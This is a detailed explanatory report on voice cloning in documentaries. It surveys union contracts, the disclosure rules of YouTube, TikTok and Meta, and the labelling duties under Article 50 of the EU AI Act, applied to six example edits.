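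Brody won the Oscar for best actor in March 2025. The following month, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences announced that using AI would neither help nor harm a film's Oscar chances. On May 1, 2026, it went further with a rule for the next awards. Acting roles are eligible only if they are "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and appear in the film's legal billing, according to the Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026). TheWrap's *Oscars Rule Changes Ban AI Actors and Overhaul International Submission Process* treats the rule chiefly as a ban on AI-generated actors such as Tilly Norwood. Brody's role would almost certainly pass, since he performed it and agreed to the changes. The rule's wording sets no limit on how much of a human performance software may alter. In 2023, the Recording Academy had restricted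 the Grammys to human creators but allowed AI material in eligible recordings.

### What SAG-AFTRA has negotiated

SAG-AFTRA, the main US union for screen and voice performers, has written AI terms into several contracts. The contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and many independent documentary makers don't, but the terms show what performers can get by bargaining together.

The video-game agreement followed a strike of nearly a year. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025) describes the agreement's terms for digital replicas of performers' voices, and Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* covers the ratified text. SAG-AFTRA (2025) provides its own summary of the terms for commercials. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) covers the film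 and television deal, which SAG-AFTRA members ratified on June 4, 2026.

| Contract | Consent | Minimum pay | Reuse and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games, to October 2028 | In signed writing, with a reasonably specific description of the use | One session fee for every 300 generated lines of about ten words | New consent for another game, except in a planned series; usage report within 90 days of release |
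| Commercials, to March 2028 | The same standard, normally 48 hours ahead | Usually 1.5 session fees per commercial, plus use and holding fees | Same advertiser and product line only; a copy of the commercial on request |
| Film and television, to June 2030 | For changes beyond what the actor was "scripted, performed and/or recorded"; for dubs, if filming starts from July 2027 | A day's pay, plus any residuals, for a replica the producer didn't make | Producer stays responsible for a replica it passes on, unless the union approves the new owner |

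The pay formulas for commercials and video games give very different results. A 30-second commercial contains about 75 words at an ordinary speaking pace, and having a replica speak them costs 1.5 session fees. Under the video-game formula, one session fee covers 3,000 words, so 75 words cost a fortieth of a fee. The commercial rate per word is therefore sixty times as high, measured in session fees, before adding the use fees that advertisers owe for running the commercial. Session fees differ between the contracts, but by far too little to close that gap. Game companies pay roughly by the amount of speech, while advertisers pay for each commercial and for how widely they show it. A filmmaker who wants to pay an estate fairly for a 300-word letter in D has to decide which of these the use resembles.

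None of this applies to ordinary clean-up. The game agreement exempts noise reduction and changes of pitch or timing, so nobody would be paid for a repair like edit A. It also waives the consent requirement for historical or biographical works, which would probably include a letter like the one in D.

The new film contract closes a gap that matters for edits like C. Producers may use a replica to alter an actor's lines without asking again if the change stays within the script. According to the Association of Talent Agents, "script" now means one the actor had received by the last day they performed the scene, so a producer can't write "fifty" into the script afterwards and claim the actor had agreed to it. This permission has no equivalent in a documentary interview, because an interviewee has no script.

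The contract also reverses the rule that let a producer use a replica to speak an actor's part in another language without the actor's consent. Lang (2026) reports in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* that voice actors in television animation are to get the improvements from the film deal as well. They approved their contract on October 29 with 94.5 percent of the vote, according to Ray (2026) in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*.

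A producer who replaces performers entirely may still have to pay. If a commercial includes a synthetic performer alongside a human on camera, the producer owes the union's benefit funds 1.5 session fees, plus use fees where they apply. The film contract permits synthetic performers in human roles only if they bring "significant additional value". Producers and the union will probably disagree about what qualifies. An arbitrator can award more than an actor would have earned.

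SAG-AFTRA's membership rules forbid members from licensing a replica for work outside a union contract. A filmmaker who wants to clone a professional narrator's voice may therefore have to sign a union contract first, even for a short film.

### Equity's position in the UK

Equity, the British performers' union, also demands consent, payment and clear information about how employers will use a recording. It has less law to rely on, because the UK has no general right of publicity and performers' rights in a recording don't stop someone from imitating the voice. The union has campaigned since 2022 for Parliament to change the law.

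In October 2025 Equity threatened to organise mass requests under data protection law, in which members would ask technology companies what material the companies held about them. Two months later it asked its film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure better AI terms. Three-quarters voted, and more than 99 percent of those said they would. The ballot was only indicative, so it showed producers how members felt but gave no legal protection to anyone who refused a scan.

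### The people behind stock voices

Companies usually make a stock voice by hiring someone to read many sentences chosen to cover the sounds of a language. The speaker often gets a flat fee and no say over which customers later use the voice. Susan Bennett, who had been a voice actor for decades, spent July 2005 recording phrases for a speech company. She knew she was recording for a computer, but not for which product. In 2011, she learned from a friend that Apple was using her voice for Siri on the iPhone.

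In 2025, the Scottish voice actor Gayanne Potter recognised her own voice in "Iona", the synthetic announcer on ScotRail trains. Potter had recorded for the speech company ReadSpeaker in 2021 and said she had not agreed to this use. The company said her contract allowed it, while Equity, the performers' union, supported Potter.

SAG-AFTRA has tried to improve these terms by making agreements with voice companies. Narrativ lets performers license a replica of their voice for audio advertisements. SAG-AFTRA tells its members that they can review each offer before accepting it and set their own price above a union minimum. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, explained a separate waiver for AI audio advertisements in a message to members. Under that waiver, performers get paid for every new commercial and can opt out, and the producer must delete all copies of the voice when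 the job ends.

Payment for each use is harder to arrange when many voices go into one model. Ethovox, a company that voice actors own and manage, is building such a model, and no contributor's voice will be identifiable in its speech. PocketGamer.biz's *SAG-AFTRA and Ethovox partner to build AI voice replicas and empower actors* reports that the company offers session fees and a continuing share of revenue. Actors can keep earning from that share after the recording session, but the amount depends on what the product earns. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Deal on AI Protections With Digital Replica Company Ethovox* reports that some union members objected to these deals because they regard any use of AI as a threat to their livelihoods.

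Services generally sell stock voices under invented first names. In the credits for F, the filmmaker should name the service and the voice, and add the real speaker's name only if the speaker has agreed, because the speaker never saw the quotations and may not want to seem to endorse them. The filmmaker could also ask the service whether the speaker earns anything from continued use, and try another service if it won't answer.

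### Who gains and who loses work

Synthetic narration costs much less than hiring a narrator. Under the union's contract for corporate and educational videos, an off-camera narrator earns $550 or $614 for the first hour, depending on the type of video, according to XR's *2025-28 SAG-AFTRA Corporate/Educational and Non-Broadcast Contract Rates*. Benefit contributions of 20.25 percent bring the cost to about $661 or $738. A film for general release may fall under another contract, but these rates are a fair guide to what a professional would charge to read the quotations in F. A subscription to a voice service costs a few dollars a month and also covers corrections made the following week.

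Many people who use these services would never have hired a narrator. By May 2024, self-published authors had released more than 40,000 audiobooks with synthetic voices through Amazon, and few of those would have earned back the cost of a studio. Cheap narration also makes it practical to add audio description for blind viewers or a dub in a language with a small audience.

Some creators can't speak, or would rather not. In July 2024 the US congresswoman Jennifer Wexton, who had lost most of her speech to a brain disease, addressed the House in a clone of her earlier voice. Other people stammer, expect listeners to mock their accent, or would be in danger if recognised. Telling them to hire an actor assumes they can pay for one, and an actor could not have given Wexton her own voice back.

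Voice actors answer that the companies that used to hire them now buy the same software. Work on corporate videos, training courses and telephone menus is probably the most exposed, because those clients want clear reading more than an individual performance. Many voice actors have also relied on these jobs to pay their rent between better ones. Losing one to a synthetic voice trained on actors' recordings is especially galling.

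There is little evidence on how synthetic voices affect earnings. In a 2022 Equity survey, 93 percent of audio artists thought AI threatened their employment, but the survey did not measure lost income. CISAC, an international body for authors' societies, forecast in 2024 that people who translate and adapt scripts for dubbing and subtitles would have 56 percent of their income at risk by 2028. The forecast did not cover dubbing actors. SAG-AFTRA valued its 2025 commercials contracts at $218.4 million in new earnings and benefit contributions over three years, compared with a projected $120 million for the previous deal. Those gains go to performers who still get hired, so the total can rise while others lose all their work.

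For a filmmaker with a budget, this is a reason to hire a reader for F, since a professional can record a few quotations in an hour. Corrections need not reduce a narrator's income either. Under the corporate contract, a narrator earns $299 for a half-hour session to re-record part of a script within 60 days. If a filmmaker had hired a narrator for the documentary and wanted to change "last May" to "last August" with software, they could ask the narrator's permission and still pay the $299.

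## What video platforms require creators to disclose

Most large platforms have rules about telling viewers that a video contains AI material. These rules are terms of service, so they apply whether or not any law does. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025 and found that just over two-thirds had explicit policies on AI content. YouTube, TikTok and Meta all expect creators to disclose when they make another person appear to say something they never said. Their rules differ on clones of the creator's own voice and on stock voices.

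### YouTube's question at upload

When creators upload a video to YouTube, they have to answer yes or no in a field named "AI use". *YouTube AI Content Labeling Update in May 2026*, a guide by the production company MiniMatters, reproduces the question, which is whether the creator used AI to make a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, to alter footage of a real event or place, or to generate a realistic scene that never happened. YouTube's current help page, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, adds AI-generated music if it is the main focus of the video.

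YouTube doesn't require creators to disclose minor edits, which it defines as mainly aesthetic changes that couldn't mislead viewers about what happened. Its examples include repairing a voice or other audio, and cloning one's own voice for voiceovers or dubs. Edits A, B and E therefore need no disclosure there.

Answering "yes" adds an "AI" label to the whole video. Tapping the label opens a note that the video's sounds or visuals "were altered or fully generated". A documentary with one synthetic word gets the same note as a fully synthetic video.

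Until May 2026, most of these labels were in the expanded description, which viewers had to open. Only videos on sensitive topics such as health, news, elections and finance had a label on the video itself. YouTube announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) that it would move the label to just below the player, or onto the picture in Shorts, its short videos. Labels for unrealistic, animated or slightly altered videos remain in the expanded description.

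It isn't obvious where the label for a voice edit belongs. According to the announcement, the prominent position is for all "photorealistic and meaningfully AI altered or generated content", which should include edit C. The help page reserves that position for photorealistic AI content, but in C the pictures are real and only one spoken word is synthetic. A filmmaker who answers "yes" can check the published video to see where the label went.

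YouTube says that a label alone doesn't affect recommendations or earnings. If creators "consistently" fail to disclose, YouTube may manually add a label, remove the video, or suspend them from the YouTube Partner Program, which lets creators earn money from their videos. The word "consistently" suggests that a single omission will usually lead to nothing worse than a label.

### The missing example

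In April 2026 YouTube's help page had a different title, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*. Its examples of what creators had to disclose included cloning someone else's voice for voiceovers or dubs, and altering audio so that a popular singer seemed to miss a note. By October both examples were gone. The page now opens by describing the duty as one to disclose "photorealistic" content, a word that normally applies to pictures.

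YouTube's examples about speech were even broader when it introduced the rule in March 2024. Its announcement, *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, listed generating a person's voice to narrate a video.

The October page still covers sound. It mentions AI audio tools and keeps the rule against making a real person appear to say something they didn't say. It also keeps the examples of fabricated advice and a public figure's fabricated confession, both of which someone could produce with a voice alone. YouTube warns that its list is incomplete, so a use isn't exempt just because it was dropped from the examples.

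The answer for edit C is therefore still "yes". The interviewee appears to say "fifty" but never said it, and changing a figure isn't an aesthetic edit. The interviewee's permission makes no difference, because the rule has no exception for consent.

Edit D very probably needs a "yes" too, since the dead person appears to read a letter aloud. A filmmaker could reasonably object that a film which announces the clone doesn't make anyone appear to have said anything, but there is little reason to rely on that argument when it saves only one click.

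The missing example matters more for licensed voice clones. If a professional narrator let a filmmaker generate the whole narration in their voice, the video plainly needed disclosure in April. Now the filmmaker could argue that the narration misleads nobody, and that YouTube would not ask for a label if the narrator had uploaded the same video. It is also unclear whether a Spanish dub in an interviewee's cloned voice needs disclosure, because the interviewee did say those things, though in English.

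Neither the April nor the October list included stock voices. MiniMatters concludes that YouTube doesn't require disclosure of ordinary AI narration over original material. This is a sensible interpretation, but it is MiniMatters' own, and the upload screen still mentions "realistic sounds" made with AI.

### Labels that YouTube adds itself

YouTube may label a video if the creator used YouTube's own AI tools, the file contains C2PA metadata, or YouTube's systems detect AI content. YouTube then notifies the creator. If the detection was wrong, the creator can usually remove the label by changing their disclosure answer to "no". Creators can't remove labels that result from YouTube's own AI tools, C2PA metadata or a manual review.

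The rule on metadata could matter to a filmmaker whose editing software records every AI edit in the exported file. The October help page, read literally, makes the label permanent for any video with C2PA metadata. The May announcement limits this to metadata showing that the content is "fully generative AI". YouTube's explanation for viewers also refers to videos made entirely with AI. The narrower rule is more plausible because C2PA metadata can also show that a video came straight from a camera.

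Detection is less likely to affect the documentary. YouTube announced that it would label a video if it finds "significant photorealistic AI use" and the creator hasn't answered the question. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026) notes that the company didn't specify its technical methods. The October help page refers more broadly to anything YouTube's systems detect as AI-generated or altered, but YouTube has not announced a detector for edited speech. In edit C, the footage is real unless the filmmaker also adjusts the interviewee's lips, and even then the change lasts about a second. Whether viewers see a label will almost certainly depend on how the filmmaker answers the question.

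YouTube has detectors for some kinds of synthetic sound. *YouTube labels AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the platform began labelling songs that its systems classify as mainly AI-generated. On December 4, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) announced a tool that finds simulated singing voices of participating artists, who can then request removal. *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026) reports that detection of speaking voices was due later in 2026, but only to improve a system that looks for people's faces. A music detector has minutes of generated sound to analyse, whereas edit C contains about half a second. Matching the interviewee's voice wouldn't help much either, because nearly all the speech in that voice is genuine.

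### TikTok and Meta

TikTok's rules explicitly mention cloned voices. Since 2023, when it introduced a labelling tool, the platform has required creators to label AI content that contains realistic images, audio or video (TikTok, 2023). The company had trouble deciding when to require a label, according to Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*. TikTok's guidelines define a person's likeness to include audio, and let creators use a clear caption, watermark or sticker instead of the official label (TikTok, 2024).

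Under TikTok's current policy, creators must label AI audio that imitates a real person's voice and any use of AI to change what someone says in a clip (Rodrigue, 2026, *TikTok AI disclosure policy*). They don't have to label generic text-to-speech voiceovers or minor edits. The entry on voice cloning makes no exception for the creator's own voice, so edit E, which YouTube exempts, appears to need a label on TikTok.

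TikTok's rule also covers edits made without AI if they show someone saying something they didn't say. If the filmmaker in C had found a real "fifty" elsewhere in the interview and pasted it in, TikTok would still expect a label, while YouTube's question now covers only AI. TikTok prohibits some content even with a label, such as AI material that could seriously mislead people about public issues. If a label is missing, TikTok may add one, restrict the video's reach or remove the post.

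TikTok also labels videos made with its own AI effects and videos uploaded with C2PA metadata. It began by reading that metadata in images and video, and planned to add audio-only files later (TikTok, 2024). The label shows whether it came from the creator, from detection or from TikTok's own tools, which TikTok (2025) describes as a recent addition. In November 2026 TikTok also opened a public checking page, but Hutchinson (2026) explains in *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* that the page looks for traces of TikTok's own AI features. A word generated in other software would not leave those traces.

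Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has the broadest wording on sound. Its help page on AI content says Meta may require a label for photorealistic video or "realistic-sounding audio" that was digitally created or altered, with AI or otherwise. One example is a reel (a short video) narrated by a realistic AI voiceover. That covers edit F, and the page makes no exception for stock voices or the creator's own voice. Read literally, the rule would also cover the noise removal in A, though Meta probably doesn't intend to require a label for that. Meta warns of possible penalties but doesn't list them on the page.

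Meta labels posts based on the AI signals it reads in a file. If the signals show that AI created the content, the post gets an "AI info" label. If they show only that AI modified it, viewers have to open a menu to find out. A filmmaker who relies on Meta's systems to label edit C should therefore expect, at most, a notice in that menu.

The table shows whether each edit, taken alone, would need a label.

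| Edit | YouTube | TikTok | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: noise removal | No | No, as a minor edit | **Uncertain**, probably no |
| B: phrase in own narration | No | **Uncertain**: a cloned voice, but a small correction | **Uncertain**, probably yes |
| C: "fifteen" to "fifty" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D: dead person's letter | **Uncertain**, probably yes | Yes | Yes |
| E: dub in own voice | No | **Uncertain**, probably yes | **Uncertain**, probably yes |
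| F: stock voice | **Uncertain**, probably no | No | Yes |

Because a label applies to a whole upload, edit C alone requires one on all three platforms. If the filmmaker instead gave the right figure in the narration and hired an actor for the letter, the English version would probably need no label on YouTube. It would still need one on Facebook because of the stock voice. A short excerpt needs a label only if it contains an edit that requires one.

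### Should a creator's own voice be exempt?

The exemption is easy to defend for edit B, in which the filmmaker impersonates nobody. In its 2024 announcement, YouTube said it wanted labels on material viewers could easily mistake for something real, not on uses that only save work or make no real difference. Correcting a month in a voice-over fits that reasoning. Viewers would learn less from an "AI" label if YouTube put it on both a corrected month and a fabricated confession.

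Labels can also hurt the creators who add them. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which AI labels reduced engagement or made people less likely to believe true claims. Someone who speaks through a clone of a lost voice, as Jennifer Wexton does, would face these effects in every video.

One of the studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that users would prefer labels on all AI content, a finding that critics who hold the disclosure view can cite. Other research found that labelling some content makes people more inclined to believe unlabelled AI content that is misleading. If viewers learn to look for the label, they may take its absence as a sign that a person actually spoke the words.

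The exemption also applies however much speech is cloned, from one phrase in a narration to an hour published every day from scripts the channel's owner has never read. The voice is the owner's, but viewers may wrongly assume that the owner knows what was said. YouTube also has to take the uploader's word that the voice is their own. On a company's channel, it may belong to a former employee.

These objections seem strongest when viewers care that the person really spoke, as they would with an apology, a voice diary or an account of an illness. YouTube could handle these cases under its existing rule, because an edit counts as minor only if it couldn't mislead viewers about what happened. It could explain this on the help page, next to the exemption. The exemption is only YouTube's, and EU law can lead to a different result for a filmmaker who relies on it.

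### How many videos get a label

Rijsbosch and colleagues carried out the most thorough recent audit, covering Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube Shorts in 2026. They collected 10,722 posts by searching for AI-related keywords and for topics where false material could harm the public, and experts examined 500 of them. The platforms had labeled only 33 percent of the deepfakes the experts identified. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

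The same team uploaded material from ten AI generators with the standard signals of AI origin still in the files, and the platforms labelled 61 percent of it. That is a poor result, because files with these signals are the easiest to identify. An earlier test by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise, had found lower rates: about half on YouTube, a third on TikTok and 14 percent on Instagram. The two tests used different generators, so better labelling may not explain all of the difference.

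Creators often leave labels off even when they aren't hiding anything. In a 2025 study by Kuipers, also summarised by Rijsbosch and colleagues, 52 percent of YouTube Shorts and 38 percent of TikTok videos that had AI hashtags also had a label. Many of the unlabelled videos presumably came from people who were willing to mention AI in a hashtag but skipped the official setting. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), the research group AI Forensics found labels on about half of the synthetic imagery in TikTok's search results, compared with 23 percent on Instagram, though the Instagram figure comes from only 13 posts. People who used Instagram on a computer saw no AI labels.

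None of these figures measures how often creators disclose voice edits. The audits covered mainly short videos and images, and the experts could count only what they recognised as synthetic. They would probably have taken an interview with one changed word as genuine, so the disclosure rate for edits like C could be far lower without the audits detecting it.

Even when a label appears, few people tap it to learn more. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram users saw "AI info" labels more than a trillion times and clicked or otherwise acted on them about 60 million times. That is roughly six actions for every 100,000 views, so almost nobody would see an explanation that appears only after a tap.

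## What EU law requires

YouTube's rules let the filmmaker dub the documentary in a clone of their own voice without telling anyone, but EU law has no such exemption. Its labelling rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and have applied since August 2, 2026. They also cover filmmakers outside the EU who expect people there to see their work. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), posting a video on the open internet is enough to meet that condition.

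The Commission, the EU's executive body, issued these guidelines on July 20, two weeks before the rules took effect. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission wrote them for the authorities that enforce Article 50, and unlike the Act, they include examples about voices.

### Marks from the provider, labels from the deployer

Two duties in Article 50 matter for voice edits. The provider, which supplies an AI system under its own name, must put machine-readable marks on the system's output and provide a way to detect them. The deployer, who uses the system for professional purposes, must tell the audience if the result is a deep fake. For the documentary, the voice software company is the provider and the filmmaker is the deployer.

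Filmmakers can't rely on the provider's machine-readable mark for disclosure, because viewers can't see or hear it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a label must be perceptible without special tools and reach people no later than their first exposure to the deep fake. A notice under layers of menus doesn't count, so the menu entry that Meta uses for AI-modified posts would not be enough for a deep fake.

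Providers of systems that were already on the market on August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to start marking. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that the EU published only on July 24, gave them this extra time, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Deployers got no extra time, but they don't have to label deep fakes that they made before August 2. This exemption seems to depend on when the deep fake was generated, not when it was published. If the filmmaker generated the reading of the letter in edit D in July, it could apparently appear in December without a label, though the European Commission encourages one.

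The duty to label doesn't apply to purely personal, non-professional use. The Commission's examples include making deep fakes of one's own household and sharing deep fakes on social media in a personal capacity. The test is whether the person regularly earns money from the activity or does it as part of their work, regardless of audience size. A hobbyist may therefore be exempt even if their video reaches a million people. The provider has to mark the output whether or not the person is exempt.

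A broadcaster or platform that only shows the finished film isn't a deployer. Neither is a client who commissions a film and lets the filmmaker decide whether to use AI. The filmmaker remains responsible for the label, and the Commission suggests using contracts to make sure distributors display it.

National market surveillance authorities, which are part of the system that checks product safety, do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office has a smaller role, mainly for companies that provide both an AI system and the general-purpose model it is built on. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, so an interviewee or a viewer could report an unlabelled edit.

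Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure is the limit for large companies and the lower one for small businesses. A one-person film company with a turnover of €80,000 could be fined at most €2,400. Authorities must also consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and whether it was deliberate.

### Which voice edits need a mark

Article 50 exempts systems from marking when they only assist with standard editing, or when they don't substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. The European Commission lists minor changes to playback speed as exempt, as well as noise removal that doesn't change the meaning or substance. It lists "synthesis of realistic speech in a specific person's voice" among the changes that require a mark.

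Noise removal can be exempt either as standard editing or because it doesn't substantially alter what the speaker said. Some noise-removal tools generate new sound, which the Commission's definition of standard editing excludes, but they can still qualify under the second exemption.

The Commission also excludes very short outputs, such as single words, from the provider's marking duty. This exclusion doesn't seem to cover the "fifty" in edit C, because it is for short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters, and the Commission defines audio separately, as a signal that people hear. Even if it did, it wouldn't excuse the filmmaker from labelling.

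People with disabilities who speak through a custom synthetic voice are exempt from marking as long as the software only conveys what they chose to say. This would cover someone in Jennifer Wexton's position. The Commission doesn't expressly repeat the exemption for labels.

Open-source voice systems have to mark their output too. But this duty doesn't cover a free model or other component that isn't a complete system. A filmmaker who downloads a model such as VoiceCraft may therefore get unmarked speech, but would still have to label it if the result is a deep fake.

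### When a synthetic voice is a deep fake

The AI Act defines a deep fake as an AI-generated or AI-altered image, sound recording or video that resembles existing people, things, places or events and that someone could wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets this to mean that the resemblance must be strong but need not be exact, and that a person's voice counts as part of the person.

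"Authentic" and "truthful" are alternatives. Content is authentic if it is what it purports to be, including how it was made and who took part, and truthful if its facts are right. Edit C is truthful about the number but not authentic, so the filmmaker can't defend it by proving that "fifty" is right.

The test for a deep fake is objective, so the filmmaker's intent does not matter. An edit meant only to spare the interviewee embarrassment is treated the same as one meant to fool people. The Commission also considers the likely audience rather than an average viewer. If that audience includes children, older people or others who are easier to mislead, a false impression among them may be enough to make the video a deep fake.

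Two of the Commission's examples of deep fakes are a newspaper podcast in which cloned voices of the regular presenters and a guest discuss the news, and a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates the company's staff. The presenters and the chief executive presumably agreed to this, and the chief executive may even have ordered the video. Consent and control over one's own voice therefore don't determine whether content meets the definition of a deep fake.

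A cloned voice for a fictional character in an audiobook, game or animation is not a deep fake if nobody is deceived about who is narrating. Neither is a radio broadcast in which AI has reduced noise or evened out the volume, as long as it doesn't alter the speakers' words "or their way of speaking". The last condition matters because current software can change the emotion in a recorded sentence. An edit that made an interviewee sound angrier would fall outside this example, even if it left every word intact.

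The Commission accepts that audiences expect special effects and artificial backgrounds in films. But it considers digital replicas of living or dead actors, simulated performances or parts of performances, and inauthentic representations of people in documentaries likely to create a false appearance.

### When a documentary counts as art

Article 50 has a lighter rule for deep fakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The deployer still has to disclose that there is a deep fake, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. At a cinema or festival, for example, the notice could be on the ticket.

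Documentary makers have some reason to think this covers them. The European Commission defines creative works as those that involve creative choices, and making a documentary involves hundreds of them. Its examples of artistic works include a film, shown in a cinema or on a streaming service, with digital replicas of dead actors "or other persons", which could almost describe edit D.

It can be difficult to tell whether a work "evidently" qualifies. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the categories strictly and excludes works whose nature might be unclear to the audience. It says documentaries may qualify in some situations but not in others. When a deep fake is both creative and informative, "the informative character should always prevail" and the ordinary labelling rules apply.

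That probably rules out the lighter rule for the 12-minute documentary, because viewers will treat its interviews and its letter as information about real people. A film that stages an openly imaginary conversation between two dead poets would have a better claim to the rule. *Roadrunner* is somewhere in between, because it played in cinemas but informed viewers about a real man. A director who released a similar film now would be taking a risk by relying on the lighter rule. Even under that rule, Neville would have had to tell viewers that the film contained a cloned voice.

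### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act doesn't specify what a label should look or sound like, but filmmakers can turn to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission announced on June 10 in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Six independent experts led the drafting and consulted more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and national governments, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that on July 8 the Commission judged the Code an adequate way to show compliance, and that the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day.

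By November 18, 266 organisations had signed at least one of the code's two sections, according to a European Commission (2026) list. The section for providers had 103 signatories and the one for deployers had 219. Resemble AI, which built the clone of Andy Warhol's voice, signed both. ElevenLabs, Adobe and Descript were not on the list. They still have to mark their output, but must show in some other way that their methods are adequate. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate but doesn't guarantee it, and Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that national authorities can still investigate a company that has signed.

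*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) generally requires providers who sign it to mark content with both digitally signed metadata attached to the file and a watermark, an imperceptible signal in the content itself.

The main tool for deployers is an icon with the capital letters "AI". One version adds the word "generated", another adds "modified", and a third leaves room for the deployer's own text. Deployers can also design an equivalent label. In *EU AI Act* (2025), written when the icon was only a proposal, the law firm Cooley doubted that it would be widely adopted. The number of signatories doesn't show whether it will be, because they are free to use something else.

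The icon has to appear at the beginning of a video and stay long enough for people to notice it. It should reappear at regular intervals where possible, and at least after interruptions such as advertising breaks. The Code also encourages deployers to show it throughout the deep fake. In the documentary, the icon would appear at the start and ideally also while the letter is being read.

The icon should be part of the picture, or at least look as if it is. YouTube's "AI" label doesn't meet this rule on ordinary videos because it appears just below the player. The European Commission accepts that deployers may rely on a platform's labelling tool if the result is clear and distinguishable, so YouTube's label might satisfy the law without following the Code. A filmmaker who puts the icon in the picture doesn't have to rely on YouTube's label, and the icon stays in the video when someone copies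 it to another site.

Audio-only content needs a spoken disclaimer. If the filmmaker released the letter as a podcast, the reading would have to begin with a short, plain-language statement that the voice is artificial, either in the language of the recording or in English. For long or live audio, deployers add reminders at regular intervals where appropriate, and at least after interruptions. These reminders can be speech, tones or earcons (short sounds with a fixed meaning).

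A short sound signal (an earcon) can replace the spoken disclaimer only if the deployer also teaches the public what it means, for instance through an information campaign. That might suit a national broadcaster, but for a single letter it would take far more effort than saying "this is an AI voice".

### What happened to the 30-second rule

The European Commission's first draft of the Code, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (December 2025), divided audio by length, but the final version dropped this division.

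| | First draft, December 2025 | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio under 30 seconds | Spoken disclaimer at the start | Spoken disclaimer at the start |
| Longer audio | Spoken disclaimers at the start, in the middle and at the end | Spoken disclaimer at the start, then reminders where appropriate and after interruptions |
| Form of the reminders | Spoken | Spoken, or a tone or earcon |
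| Icon for video on a platform | Could be just outside the frame | In the picture, or apparently in it |

The draft's old rule set an arbitrary cutoff, so a 31-second clip needed three disclaimers while a 29-second clip needed only one. The podcast version of a 300-word letter, which takes about two minutes to read, would have needed three. It now needs one, plus a reminder if an advertisement interrupts it.

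Neither version deals well with very short edits. In an audio release of the interview, the synthetic "fifty" would last about half a second, and the disclaimer before it would take several times as long. A deployer could mention the edit at the start of the programme instead, since the European Commission allows early notice. But listeners who join later would miss it, and the Commission expects deployers to repeat the notice if they can foresee this.

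### Real pictures with a synthetic voice

The Code doesn't make clear which label edit D needs if the cloned voice reads the letter over genuine photographs of the letter's writer. This is probably the most common way for a documentary to use a cloned voice.

Bontcheva and colleagues have separate rules for visual and audio deep fakes. A visual deep fake needs an icon, and a spoken notice is optional. An audio deep fake needs a spoken disclaimer and, if a screen is available, an icon "in addition to the audible disclaimer". The filmmaker therefore needs only the icon if the letter scene is a manipulated video, but needs both the icon and the spoken disclaimer if only the voice is the deep fake.

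The wording of the Code and the Commission's guidelines gives good reason to think the icon is enough. The Code introduces the spoken disclaimer for cases where visual disclosure isn't possible, such as audio-only content, and a film can show the icon on screen. The Code's examples of available screens are a car display and a smartphone, so the provision seems to be meant for podcasts and music. The guidelines also describe video as a sequence of images that may come with synchronised sound, which suggests treating the film as one piece of content.

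But an icon alone works poorly here. Viewers who see "AI" over an old photograph will probably think the photograph is fake, and they may still believe the voice is real. The Code encourages deployers to say which part AI has changed, but does not require it. A person who is blind or listening from the next room would get no notice unless the filmmaker provided an audible one. The Code requires accessible labels where EU accessibility law applies, but that law may not cover a small producer's film.

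The Code's first draft was a little clearer. It listed "image-sound" as one combination in a category for mixed content, for which it specified only an icon. The final version omits this category.

The icon-only reading seems slightly better supported by the text, but in edit D filmmakers could satisfy both readings by adding a label that mentions the voice and having the narrator disclose it in a sentence before the letter. Edit C is more awkward, because a spoken disclaimer would interrupt the interview to explain a single word. That is another reason to leave "fifteen" in the soundtrack and correct it with a caption.

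### The six edits under Article 50

Applied to the documentary, and taking each edit alone, the rules lead to these answers.

| Edit | Must the provider mark it? | Must the filmmaker label it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: noise removal | No | No | The words and the way of speaking stay the same |
| B: phrase in own narration | Yes | Probably not | The correction hardly affects what viewers believe |
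| C: "fifteen" to "fifty" | Yes | Yes | The interviewee never gave this answer |
| D: dead person's letter | Yes | Yes | The writer never read the letter aloud |
| E: dub in own voice | Yes | Probably yes | A whole narration imitates a real person |
| F: stock voice | Yes | Arguable | It depends on whether the voice resembles an "existing" person |

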